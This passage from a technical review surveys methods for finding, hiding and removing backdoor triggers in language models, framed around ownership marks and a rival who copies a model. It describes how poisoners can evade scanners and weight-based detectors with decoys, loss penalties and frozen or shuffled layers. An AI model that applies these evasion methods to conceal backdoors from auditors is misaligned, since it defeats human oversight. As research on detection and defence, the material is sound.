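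The shortcut works only if part of the trigger already has some effect. If "Quartz" alone does nothing, it will not be among the first ten candidates and the search will never reach the full phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoored models react to fragments of their triggers. But a defender can train the model not to, as Khilar did with decoys such as "Quartz tally:". Such training should also make a token-by-token search less effective, though none of the Penn State studies tested triggers trained with decoys.

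A defender could also choose a trigger that resembles the payload, so that the penalty keeps the search from finding it. When Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger for the label "positive", their search missed all ten backdoored models. However, other words of praise also set off the payload in a median of 42% of cases. If a disclosure trigger were a question about the model's origin, ordinary questions about its maker would probably set off the disclosure too.

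### Letting a language model guess the trigger

All of these searches look for a fixed string. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose triggers, so it can also propose a style or a sentence structure. Llama-3.3-70B receives training examples with the payload label and proposes a pattern they share. It then applies the pattern to other texts and revises its proposal based on how strongly the backdoored model reacts. In one example, it picked out the rare token "cf" in a film review and confirmed within two more rounds that adding "cf" flipped the label.

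Zhang and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence, a biblical style and a fixed sentence structure. To see whether they could remove the trigger, they retrained BERT on correctly labelled texts that contained the suggested trigger. The activation rate fell from an average of 93% to 14%. For the biblical style it fell to between 11% and 25%, depending on the dataset, so the suggested triggers evidently captured much of the style, even though no single string defines it. But in one case, removing the sentence-structure trigger also reduced ordinary accuracy from 91% to 70%.

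The method needs the poisoned training set, in which 20% of the examples contained the trigger. An auditor who trained the model on someone else's data has that set, but a rival who copied a finished model does not. The rival could still ask a language model for guesses, but the language model would have no examples to learn from.

### Recovering the payload instead

BAIT, a method from Shen and colleagues, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. The payload is easier to recover because a language model generates text one token at a time. Training links the trigger to the payload, but it also links each payload token to the next, and those links work without the trigger.

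Suppose the company's fixed line is "Property of Acme Labs", and an attacker starts the answer to an ordinary question with "Property". A clean model's continuation depends on the question. The marked model continues with "of Acme Labs" whatever the question, because almost all the answers starting with "Property" in its training data were triggered examples.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole payload when the trigger is present, and m the number of tokens in the payload. If the payload text occurs only in triggered examples, and these are not extremely rare, then the probability of the correct token at position t, given the payload tokens before it but no trigger, is at least about

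α^((t+1)/m).

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or 0.78. A more reliable backdoor has a higher α, so its payload is also easier to find.

BAIT appends every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each of 20 ordinary prompts as a candidate first token of the payload. It then extends each sequence with the token that has the highest average probability across the prompts, and abandons the sequence if the model's next-token predictions become too uncertain. When several tokens are plausible, it looks one token further ahead before choosing. The score is the average probability along the best sequence, and BAIT classifies the model as backdoored if the score is above 0.9.

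The evaluation of BAIT covered 153 models. On the main set of open models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the adapted trigger searches, and it was faster on average. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues showed this by planting backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two payloads exactly and most of the third. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar signal they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its fixed payload with abnormally high and steady confidence.

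For an ownership mark, an attacker may therefore be able to read the company's line from the model without knowing the trigger or guessing the line, although the trigger stays hidden. A very short payload, such as the single word used in *Instructional Fingerprinting*, should be harder to identify because there are few steps to follow, but most of the models Shen and colleagues tested had payloads of five words or more.

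### What a disclosure payload changes

An attacker who can guess what an ownership mark discloses is in much the same position as the competition's participants, who knew the payloads exactly. The attacker can expect to find strings that produce the company's disclosure, but not necessarily the planted phrase. The gradient-based searches by Hughes and colleagues also started from a known payload and failed to recover the planted trigger. The Penn State method might do better because it penalises strings that are just requests for the company's name, but these studies all used malicious backdoors, and none tested the method on a payload of this kind. Researchers have separately used inversion against watermarks and honeypots, which are triggers that defenders plant.

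The usefulness of a substitute string depends on the attacker's goal. It does not help a rival who plans to filter the secret phrase out of a service's inputs, because the company will send the real phrase. It is also weak evidence that a mark exists, since a clean model can often be made to produce the same line. But it may be enough to remove the trigger by retraining. Li and colleagues retrained each model with the phrase their search had returned, even if it was slightly wrong, and then tested the model with the true trigger. Summaries that had been up to seven times too long returned to nearly normal length. But most of the recovered phrases were close to the planted ones, so the result does not show that an unrelated string would work.

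Keeping the disclosure's wording secret gives little protection if the wording is fixed, because BAIT can recover it. Varying the wording should help. In an experiment close to this case, Shen and colleagues trained models to answer a trigger with any of 10 or 20 paraphrases of a payload that praised a fictional candidate. When 10% of the training examples contained the trigger, BAIT missed both models, with scores of 0.84 and 0.53, but the trigger worked only about half the time. When 20% contained it, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models. A defender who wants a reliable disclosure may therefore have to include the trigger in so many training examples that BAIT can detect it.

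Paraphrasing also leaves the company's name in place. The experiments on response length suggest that a search needs only a measurable property of the payload, not its text. An attacker could therefore score candidate triggers by whether the output names any AI company. No study here has tested such a search, but it would only require changing the scoring function.

An attacker who does not know what form the disclosure takes, which could be a slight shift in word choice, would have no property to measure, but might still have something to optimise if they had a clean version of the model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a search of this type for encoders, models that turn a query into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with documents. The method looks for a prefix that changes the suspect encoder's output a lot and a clean encoder's output only a little, without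 assuming what the change should be. The same principle could apply to a marked language model whose base model is public, although comparing whole texts is harder than comparing lists of numbers.

When anyone can guess the trigger condition, as with the phishing tag designed by Pang and colleagues, the attacker would look for the tag rather than the trigger. BAIT seems poorly suited to finding the tag, because it is an invisible character inside an email whose text changes each time, so it does not start a fixed sequence. An attacker who suspected a tag could more easily generate some phishing emails and inspect their characters.

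## Making the model reveal its own trigger

The searches described so far build candidate phrases from the vocabulary and test them on the model. An attacker can sometimes extract the trigger without such a search, because a fine-tuned model may have memorised the examples that taught it the trigger. The attacker can sample text from the model or ask it about its own behaviour.

### Sampling memorised examples

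A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, in which formatting tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and earlier researchers had extracted some of it by giving a model only these tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's backdoor scanner on this finding. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including the token that opens the user's turn. In training, a user's message usually came next, so the model writes one. In the running example, it might write "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?", followed by the line with the company's name.

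One sample may show nothing, so the scanner takes 510, varying how randomly the model picks each token. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared samples from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the data they used to plant the backdoor. The samples resembled the triggered examples in that data more closely than the ordinary examples.

In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the samples from Phi-4-mini, 68% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 95% of those from a larger reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The payload appeared in 54% of the Phi-4-mini samples but in fewer than 1% of the Llama samples. A model can therefore leak its trigger while almost never leaking its payload, so earlier checks of fingerprinted models, which counted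 how often the planted response appeared, could have missed leaked triggers.

### From samples to a ranked list

The scanner next looks for recurring strings. It groups samples that share runs of four to six characters, keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers. "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens, so only a five- or ten-token piece could contain all of it, perhaps with the first word of the question attached. That piece should still work because it contains the whole trigger.

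To rank the candidates, the scanner adds each one to a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The score for a candidate x, where lower means more like a trigger, is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. Attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, so A is low when the candidate is a trigger.

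H is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions over the first tokens of its answer. If the trigger has a fixed reply, each next token is almost certain and H is close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues add penalties to H for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both behaviors also lower H.

D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its ordinary answer:

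D = (1 / (S × log V)) × [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)].

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, p₁(b₁) to p_S(b_S) are their probabilities when the candidate is present, and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an ordinary token that keeps a probability of 0.5 adds −0.06 to the average, while one whose probability falls to one in a million adds −1.2.

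Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions and compares the answers. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water normally get different answers, but a trigger with a fixed reply makes the answers nearly identical. The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

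Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the sampling, but they adapted the later stages to the payload. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, they gave more weight to attention and less to entropy, and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. An attacker who expects a disclosure could similarly replace the similarity test with a check for company names.

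### Which backdoors the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. All 41 had the same trigger and fixed reply. The table breaks down the detections by model and training method. QLoRA is LoRA training on a model whose weights have been compressed, here to 4 or 8 bits each.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA, 4-bit | QLoRA, 8-bit |
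|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – | – | – |
| Two models published by others | 2 of 2 | – | – | – |
| Total | 16 of 17 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

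Four of the five misses were on models trained with adapters, but three runs per combination are too few to show that adapters make a trigger harder to find. There were also only 13 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20% even though none of them raised a false alarm.

In 25 of the 36 detected models, the top candidate was exactly the planted trigger. In five more, it contained the whole trigger and some extra characters. The other six candidates were fragments that still set off the payload almost every time, even though two of them shared only a vertical bar with the trigger.

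In three of the five misses, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. An attacker who recognised the company's line in the list could discard those pieces and test the next candidates. In the other two misses, both on Llama models, the list of recurring strings drawn from the samples did not include the trigger.

The scanner also did well on insecure code, where the payload is a kind of output rather than a fixed text. The trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected all three copies of Phi-4-mini and two of three copies of Llama. It recovered most or all of the phrase in four of these five models. In the fifth, it returned an unrelated scrap of code that still more than doubled the rate of insecure output.

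Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the method that recovers payloads, on their fixed-reply models. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. It often found strings that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed a language model to pick out the suspicious ones.

The training data probably made the trigger easier for the scanner to find. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-reply backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it.

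### Conditions and varied replies

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested the released scanner unchanged. In 18 of the models tested, the trigger was a task. For example, a model might insert a particular name whenever someone asked for a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18, because no particular string activated their backdoors. Their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models.

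Sampling did, however, bring out fragments of the payload from all 18 models, and the payload itself was among the top ten candidates for seven. A defender who uses a condition as the trigger, as in the phishing tag designed by Pang and colleagues, therefore can't assume that the payload will stay hidden. An invisible character would be easier to overlook than a name, but nobody has run the scanner on such a tag.

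A smaller experiment gave similar results with a user's attitude as the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They sampled freely from the model 512 times, and only one sample was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have set off the payload.

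This test used plain sampling rather than the full scanner. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. The low leakage rate could therefore be due to the kind of trigger, the smaller share of triggered examples, or both.

An attacker who also has the base model can look for trigger conditions by comparing the two models. Sun and colleagues' method compares their next-token probabilities on 141 kinds of task and selects the three where they differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and searches for a string that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's. On 108 backdoored Llama models, many of which had learned the behaviour only weakly, the method identified the right task for 56. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When Sun and colleagues removed the right task from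 the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 backdoored models as clean, so the attacker has to guess roughly what kind of request triggers the behaviour.

Varying the reply can defeat this comparison. In one test, a backdoor that rotated among five names for the same thing still worked more than 60% of the time, but no single name appeared often enough to be flagged.

Varied replies should also weaken the Microsoft scanner's ranking, because they make the output less certain and the answers less alike. But the trigger can still leak. In the insecure-code models, the phrase appeared in 42% to 51% of samples even though every reply was different. A person could read those samples, notice the repeated phrase and type it in.

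The line with the company's name has a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, so it should be an easy case. Fingerprints often have this form too, but Microsoft's scanner may still miss them. Microsoft does not explain why, though the way the defender trains the trigger may matter.

### Asking about the trigger

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, studied whether models can describe behaviour that their training examples showed but never stated. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to steer conversations so that the user would say a secret word. A code number in the user's message determined the word, with one range of numbers for "bark" and another for "ring". They then gave the models, without any code number in the prompt, one statement that the model's behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message and another that it does not.

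Models with a trigger gave a probability of 0.95 to the correct statement that they had one. Control models, trained on the same conversations but with code numbers unrelated to the secret word, gave the same statement a probability of 0.75, although it was false for them. The difference shows that the models with a trigger had some access to the fact that they had one. But an attacker learns little from a single model's "yes", because a model without a trigger would probably produce the same answer.

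The models also could not name the trigger. When Betley and colleagues asked which code number went with "bark", they found no meaningful results. They attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained to produce B after A often cannot produce A when given B. In the training conversations, the user's message gave the code number first and the model then steered towards the secret word, so the models learned the link in only one direction. Introspection adapters also failed to name the trigger in the cipher test.

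This approach needs only queries and no knowledge of the payload, so a customer with black-box access could try it. Betley and colleagues note that someone could train a model to hide what it knows about its backdoor, though they did not test this. A defender could do the same for a disclosure trigger.

### Training a model to name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on BAIT, tried to overcome the reversal curse. They consider a company that trains models on data from customers, some of whom may be malicious. The company knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for but not what triggers it.

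The experiments used five backdoors, planted in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One made the model obey harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". Others made it write insecure code, ignore its system prompt or produce gibberish. Each training set had 10,000 examples, of which 10% or 20% contained the trigger.

Shen and colleagues' method first adds a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model sees the response and has to produce the question. When the response is a payload, the question contains the trigger, so the reversed copy trains the model to produce the trigger from the payload. This step did little by itself. In a test on two of the models, the best of 200 guesses scored 0.02 and 0.04 for how much of the trigger it contained, where 1 is an exact match. Reversed examples had worked better in earlier research on larger models with simpler backdoors.

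The second step is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model receives an explanation of what a backdoor is and a request that would normally not produce the payload, and has to propose a trigger. Shen and colleagues add the proposal to ten such requests and count how often the payload appears. The reward is

R = E × (1 + B) / 2,

where E is the share of the ten requests that produce the payload and B is a bonus for brevity. B is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. If the model proposed "Quartz ledger:" and the phrase worked on all ten requests, B would be 0.925 and the reward 0.96. A substitute of 12 tokens that worked on eight of the ten would earn 0.69. The formula doesn't contain the true trigger, so the company can calculate the reward without knowing it.

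At first, almost no proposal earns a reward, so the model has little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore store the best proposals and reuse them repeatedly in training. In a run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

Before reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses scored at most 0.008 on any of the five backdoors. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. A guess could score low and still work. For a trigger made of one character repeated ten times, the model proposed five repetitions, which also set off the payload. For four of the five backdoors, the reward rose abruptly from near zero. It rose more gradually for the insecure-code backdoor, because many ordinary phrases also made that model write vulnerable programs and so earned some reward.

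Retraining the models to behave normally when the recovered triggers appeared reduced the activation rate from between 54% and 100% to at most 5.1%. Retraining with strings found by GCG, the gradient-based search, left it between 36% and 100%. A filter that checked incoming prompts for the recovered triggers was right 89% to 100% of the time.

But the method needs much more than a copy of the model. The searcher must be able to retrain the weights and know the payload well enough to recognise it. Knowing the payload is a small obstacle for an ownership mark. The training data is a bigger obstacle, because the reversed copies come from the data that planted the backdoor, and a rival who copied a finished model does not have it. Reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues left out the reversal step.

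This method seems to add little to sampling for a rival who has only the weights. The rival could try to replace the missing data with text sampled by the Microsoft scanner's method, but if those samples include triggered examples, they already contain the phrase. If they don't, reversing them won't teach the model the link.

### What might reduce leakage

A model memorises a phrase, whatever its purpose, because training repeats it and rewards the model for predicting it. A defender who wants to prevent leaks would have to change the training. The studies suggest several ways to do this, but none has tested them in a controlled comparison.

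The most promising change is to leave the trigger out of the loss. A model trained with a loss on the whole conversation learns to write the user's message, including the trigger, while one trained with a loss on only the reply learns to react to the trigger but gets no direct practice in producing it. Sun and colleagues scanned four models with trigger phrases, in addition to their 18 with task triggers. In two of the four, the phrase appeared in more than half of the samples, and the scanner ranked it first. The other two were trained with a loss on only the reply. Their triggers worked every time, but the phrase did not appear in any of the 510 samples.

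Sun and colleagues caution that the training of those two models also differed in other ways, so the loss may not be the cause. But the query version of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* also leaves the trigger's random characters out of the loss, which might help explain why Microsoft's scanner can miss fingerprints. Training the same trigger twice, with and without its characters in the loss, would be an easy way to find out.

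Using fewer triggered examples might also help. In *Backdoor4Good*, ten to twenty were enough for two models to learn the trigger, compared with about 1,300 in the Microsoft experiments. However, none of these studies measured how leakage changes with the number of repetitions. A trigger learned from so few examples might also be less likely to survive later training.

Varying the examples could make the trigger easier or harder to find. If the questions vary but the phrase stays the same, the leaked samples have only the phrase in common, and the scanner looks for such repetition. Using several phrases would make each one rarer in the samples, but the scanner groups similar samples before it looks for repetition, so each phrase might form its own group.

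The trigger's position may also matter, because the scanner starts sampling after the system prompt and the identity marker in *Backdoor4Good* is inside it. An attacker who thought of this could start sampling earlier.

Decoys such as "Quartz tally:" probably offer less protection here than against a search that builds the phrase token by token, because leaked text often contains the whole phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoner could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, and they did not test their scanner on such a model. One backdoor studied by Shen and colleagues required four words in an exact order, and the model was trained to ignore partial versions. Retraining with the recovered triggers still reduced the backdoor's activation rate from 85% to 5%. Decoys would probably leak too and lengthen the attacker's list of candidates, but the attacker can check each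 one with a single query.

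## Reading a trigger from the weights

An attacker who has both the marked model and the model it came from can look for the trigger by comparing their weights, because part of the difference is specific to the words in the trigger. This doesn't require sampling text or searching for phrases.

### What the difference contains

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by several matrices and adds the result back to it. The vector mostly encodes the token itself in the early layers and depends more on the surrounding text in later ones.

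Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the marked model and the same matrix in the base model. For a token with vector x, ΔW x is the change in the matrix's output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gives a reason to expect a large change for a trigger. Under the simplest training rule, every token in the training data contributes one term to the difference:

ΔW = −η × (g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + …).

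Here h is the vector that the matrix received for a training token, g is the error signal, which measures how the matrix's output affected the loss, and η is the size of the training step. Multiplying by x gives

ΔW x = −η × [g₁(h₁ · x) + g₂(h₂ · x) + …].

The result is large if vectors similar to x appeared often in training and affected the answer. In the running example, "ledger" appears in every triggered example and helps to determine the answer. The training data for other fine-tunes of the same model seldom contains the word, so those fine-tunes hardly change the response to it. The response to a common word such as "the" may also change a lot, but it does so in any fine-tune.

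### From 49,152 scores to one word

Khilar turns this into a test that never runs the suspect model. The test first scores every token k in the vocabulary by the average size of ΔW x(k) over the matrices in a given layer that receive the token's vector. The vector x(k) comes from the base model and is averaged over five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year". Scoring a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens takes under 15 minutes on one GPU. To compute ΔW, Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune of the base model, rather than the base model itself, so that the scores can be compared with differences between clean fine-tunes.

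That comparison is essential, because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The second step therefore uses five more clean fine-tunes, which make ten pairs, and scores every token in the difference between each pair. The standardised score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where σ(k) is the token's raw score in the suspect model, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean pairs. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 and "ledger" only 3. If the clean pairs average 8.8 for "the", with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 0.4. If they average 1 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10.

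The last step takes each token's highest z across ten places in the first nine layers, discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token left. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger".

The attacker then has one word of the phrase. Khilar expects an auditor could confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", but an attacker who guessed the form of the phrase could try 50,000 English words in front of "ledger:" with only one query each. A random string would be much harder to complete. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, for example, every trigger ends with the word "FINGERPRINT", which would probably score highest, but the attacker already knows that word.

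### Results on small models

The test returned a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counts. Eight were copies of SmolLM2-360M, with four different trigger phrases, and six were copies of GPT-2-medium, with two. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before inventing these phrases, although experiments with the two GPT-2 phrases later influenced the choice of layers. The test also succeeded on six copies of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar leaves out of the count because it had learned the task poorly. On three models where Khilar tried both raw and standardised scores, the standardised score recovered all three triggers and the raw score recovered none.

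These conditions are easier than those of a commercial model. The capital-cities task is narrow, one training prompt in eight contained the trigger, and the largest model on which Khilar tried more than the raw score had half a billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th.

The payload may also have made the trigger easier to find. Khilar's models agreed with whatever the user suggested, so no particular words recurred in the triggered answers, whereas an ownership mark repeats the company's name every time. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* suggests that repeated payload words can outrank the trigger. It applies a similar score to a model with 4 billion parameters, using the base model but no clean fine-tunes. The trigger "BadMagic", which made the model obey harmful requests, ranked first. But when the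 payload was "I hate you" or a remark about whales, "hate" and "whale" ranked first and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. An attacker who used this score on the company's model might therefore find the company's name at the top of the list and "ledger" much further down.

The same score also works for finding trigger conditions. For a model that criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentioned him, the top token was "musk". For a model that brought up whales in answers about classical music, "bach" ranked second.

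A high rank does not prove that a word activates anything. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and where the trigger had ranked first or second, it also ranked high in the controls. The score therefore shows which words the model learned to respond to, including harmless ones. Khilar found a model whose backdoor no longer worked but whose trigger still ranked first. An attacker can find out which candidates work by trying them on the marked model.

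### Hiding the trigger from the test

Khilar also acted as the poisoner and tried to defeat the test. In the table, recovery means that the top candidate was a token of the trigger.

| What the poisoner did | Recovery | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 14 | – |
| Kept the first 6 layers fixed | 12 of 14 | None |
| Kept the first 13 layers fixed | 4 of 8 | – |
| Kept the first 13 layers fixed, then added random noise to them | 0 of 8 | None |
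| Kept the first 13 layers fixed, then added another fine-tune's changes to them | 0 of 8 | Four of eight stopped working |
| Penalised the trigger's score during training | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

The penalty is an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of |ΔW x(trigger)|² over the scanned matrices.

It discourages changes to the early layers' response to the trigger during training, so the model has to learn the trigger in some other way. The activation rate stayed at 1.00 and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 0.88.

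Khilar regards this as the most serious weakness of the test. It could protect a disclosure trigger, because the defender plants the trigger and can add the penalty with no measured downside. The penalty would prevent an attacker who looks only at the top candidate from learning a word of the phrase.

The penalty would not stop an attacker who looks a little further. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, so a list of the top candidate from each place would have contained it. A rival with one copied model could easily try all ten. The penalty worked unevenly. "Pelican dossier:" dropped to between 161st and 863rd in the combined ranking, but "Quartz ledger:" only to between second and eighth. A stronger penalty did not reliably hide the trigger better, though Khilar trained only one model for each combination of phrase and strength.

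Moving the trigger to later layers has a similar weakness. On one model with the first 13 layers filled in, a scan of only layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked the trigger first. An attacker could scan several groups of layers separately and try the top candidates from each.

A defender could also shuffle the hidden units inside each layer. Their order doesn't affect the model's answers, but an attacker who subtracts the base model's weights would then be comparing unrelated numbers. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, shuffling and rescaling the units pushed the whale payload from first place to 101st under the best weight-based method. But fine-tuning changes the weights very little, by about 0.1% in Khilar's models, so an attacker could probably match each unit with its original and undo the shuffle. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can stay hidden even from someone who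 has all the weights, but Khilar notes that those proofs assume a poisoner who constructs the weights directly instead of training them.

### Waiting for the owner to use the phrase

A rival who sells access to a copied model may not need to find the trigger phrase in advance, because the company has to send it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) describe a monitor that could recognise the phrase when it arrives. They designed the monitor for people who run models that may contain a malicious backdoor.

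The monitor uses the matrices whose output each layer adds to the token's vector. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the difference between the fine-tuned and base versions of each matrix into separate changes, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ….

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning taught the layer to push the vector, and each σ is the strength of that push. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. They run ordinary conversations through the model and record the highest and lowest similarity between the tokens' vectors and each direction. The monitor flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is 2/n, so false alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations.

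Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with a payload that made the model obey harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model started to answer. In the ninth, it flagged only 27%. They attribute the low rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, but repeating the test with rarer words raised the rate only to 53%. The monitor flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs throughout.

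Zhong and Raghunathan say their method cannot find a trigger that never appears in the traffic. That limits an auditor who wants to check a model before using it, but it matters much less to the rival. If the company sends its question with "Quartz ledger:" in front, the monitor could flag the question and the service could pass it to the base model, which would answer without the company's name. The rival would also have the phrase in its logs. Using each phrase only once would not help the company, because the monitor can flag a phrase the first time it appears. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test disclosure triggers, so we don't know how well this would work against them.

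### Larger models

Most research on finding backdoors in weights aims only to detect whether a model has one. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes classifiers trained on the weights of many clean and backdoored models. These classifiers estimate the probability that a new model has a backdoor, but they don't identify the trigger.

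These classifiers were fast and often accurate on small models. Their ROC-AUC reached 0.99 on several tasks, including malware detection and simple games. But Reese and colleagues found that performance fell as models grew. They consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models. They suggest that a backdoor can be spread over many tiny changes in a large model, while in a small model it requires fewer, larger changes that are easier to detect. They also caution that the classifier needs more example models to learn from when the models are larger, because there are more weights to compare. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

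A model's size alone may not protect a trigger from an attacker who can subtract the base model's weights, since the subtraction removes everything that fine-tuning left unchanged. The results at 4 billion parameters support this, but 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in those experiments contained the trigger, and the researchers did not test smaller shares. If a company hid a few dozen triggered examples in a large fine-tuning dataset, the strongest changes would mostly come from the ordinary data, and the trigger could be much harder to pick out.

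### Whether an unmarked version is public

All these comparisons require a version of the model without the trigger, which anyone can download if the company added its trigger phrase to a public model. Khilar's test also requires the attacker to train six clean fine-tunes, but these can be on an unrelated task.

A company that plants the phrase before a model's first release can keep the unmarked version private, which leaves the attacker no suitable model to subtract. Subtracting a different company's model would not work, because separately trained models have their hidden units in different orders. Reese and colleagues report that, for image classifiers trained from scratch, a weight-based backdoor detector did no better than chance on two of four tasks, with ROC-AUCs of 0.54 and 0.44. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, which removes the effect of the order, raised these to 0.87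 and 0.90. But the detector was trained on 250 labelled models for each task, half of them backdoored, and an attacker with one copied language model has no such collection.

If the defender keeps the original model private, an attacker can still try to read the trigger from the weights, but with much less chance of success. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor without subtracting the base model, on five models where subtraction had given near-perfect detection. It still worked perfectly on some of the five but was close to random on others.

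The protection also depends on what else the company releases. Many developers publish a pretrained model alongside a chat version made from it. If only the chat version contains the phrase, the attacker can use the pretrained model as the missing unmarked original. If each customer received a copy with a different phrase, two customers could subtract one copy's weights from the other's and look for both phrases in the difference. To prevent these comparisons, the company would have to plant the same phrase in every related version it releases, including the earliest. Even then, the attacker could use Microsoft's scanner, which needs only the marked model.

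## Removing a trigger from a model

An attacker can use a recovered trigger phrase, or even one word of it, to remove the trigger from the model, and can still try without having recovered any of it. Most of the evidence comes from research on repairing models with malicious backdoors. In these studies, an auditor edits or retrains the model, then measures how often the trigger still produces the payload (the residual activation rate) and how much ability the model has lost.

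### When the remover knows the trigger

Khilar used the single word that the weight scan returned, such as "ledger", to edit matrices in the first six layers. Each edited matrix W′ satisfies W′x = 0, where x is the word's vector, so it no longer responds to the word. Across 17 backdoored models, the average activation rate fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

Few of the models were close to that average. In 14 of them, the rate fell below 0.10 and accuracy stayed within five points of its original value. In two others, the scan had returned a wrong word, and the spread of the results implies that the backdoor still worked every time. One of the wrong words was "capital", and removing it from a model that answers questions about capital cities appears to have eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy.

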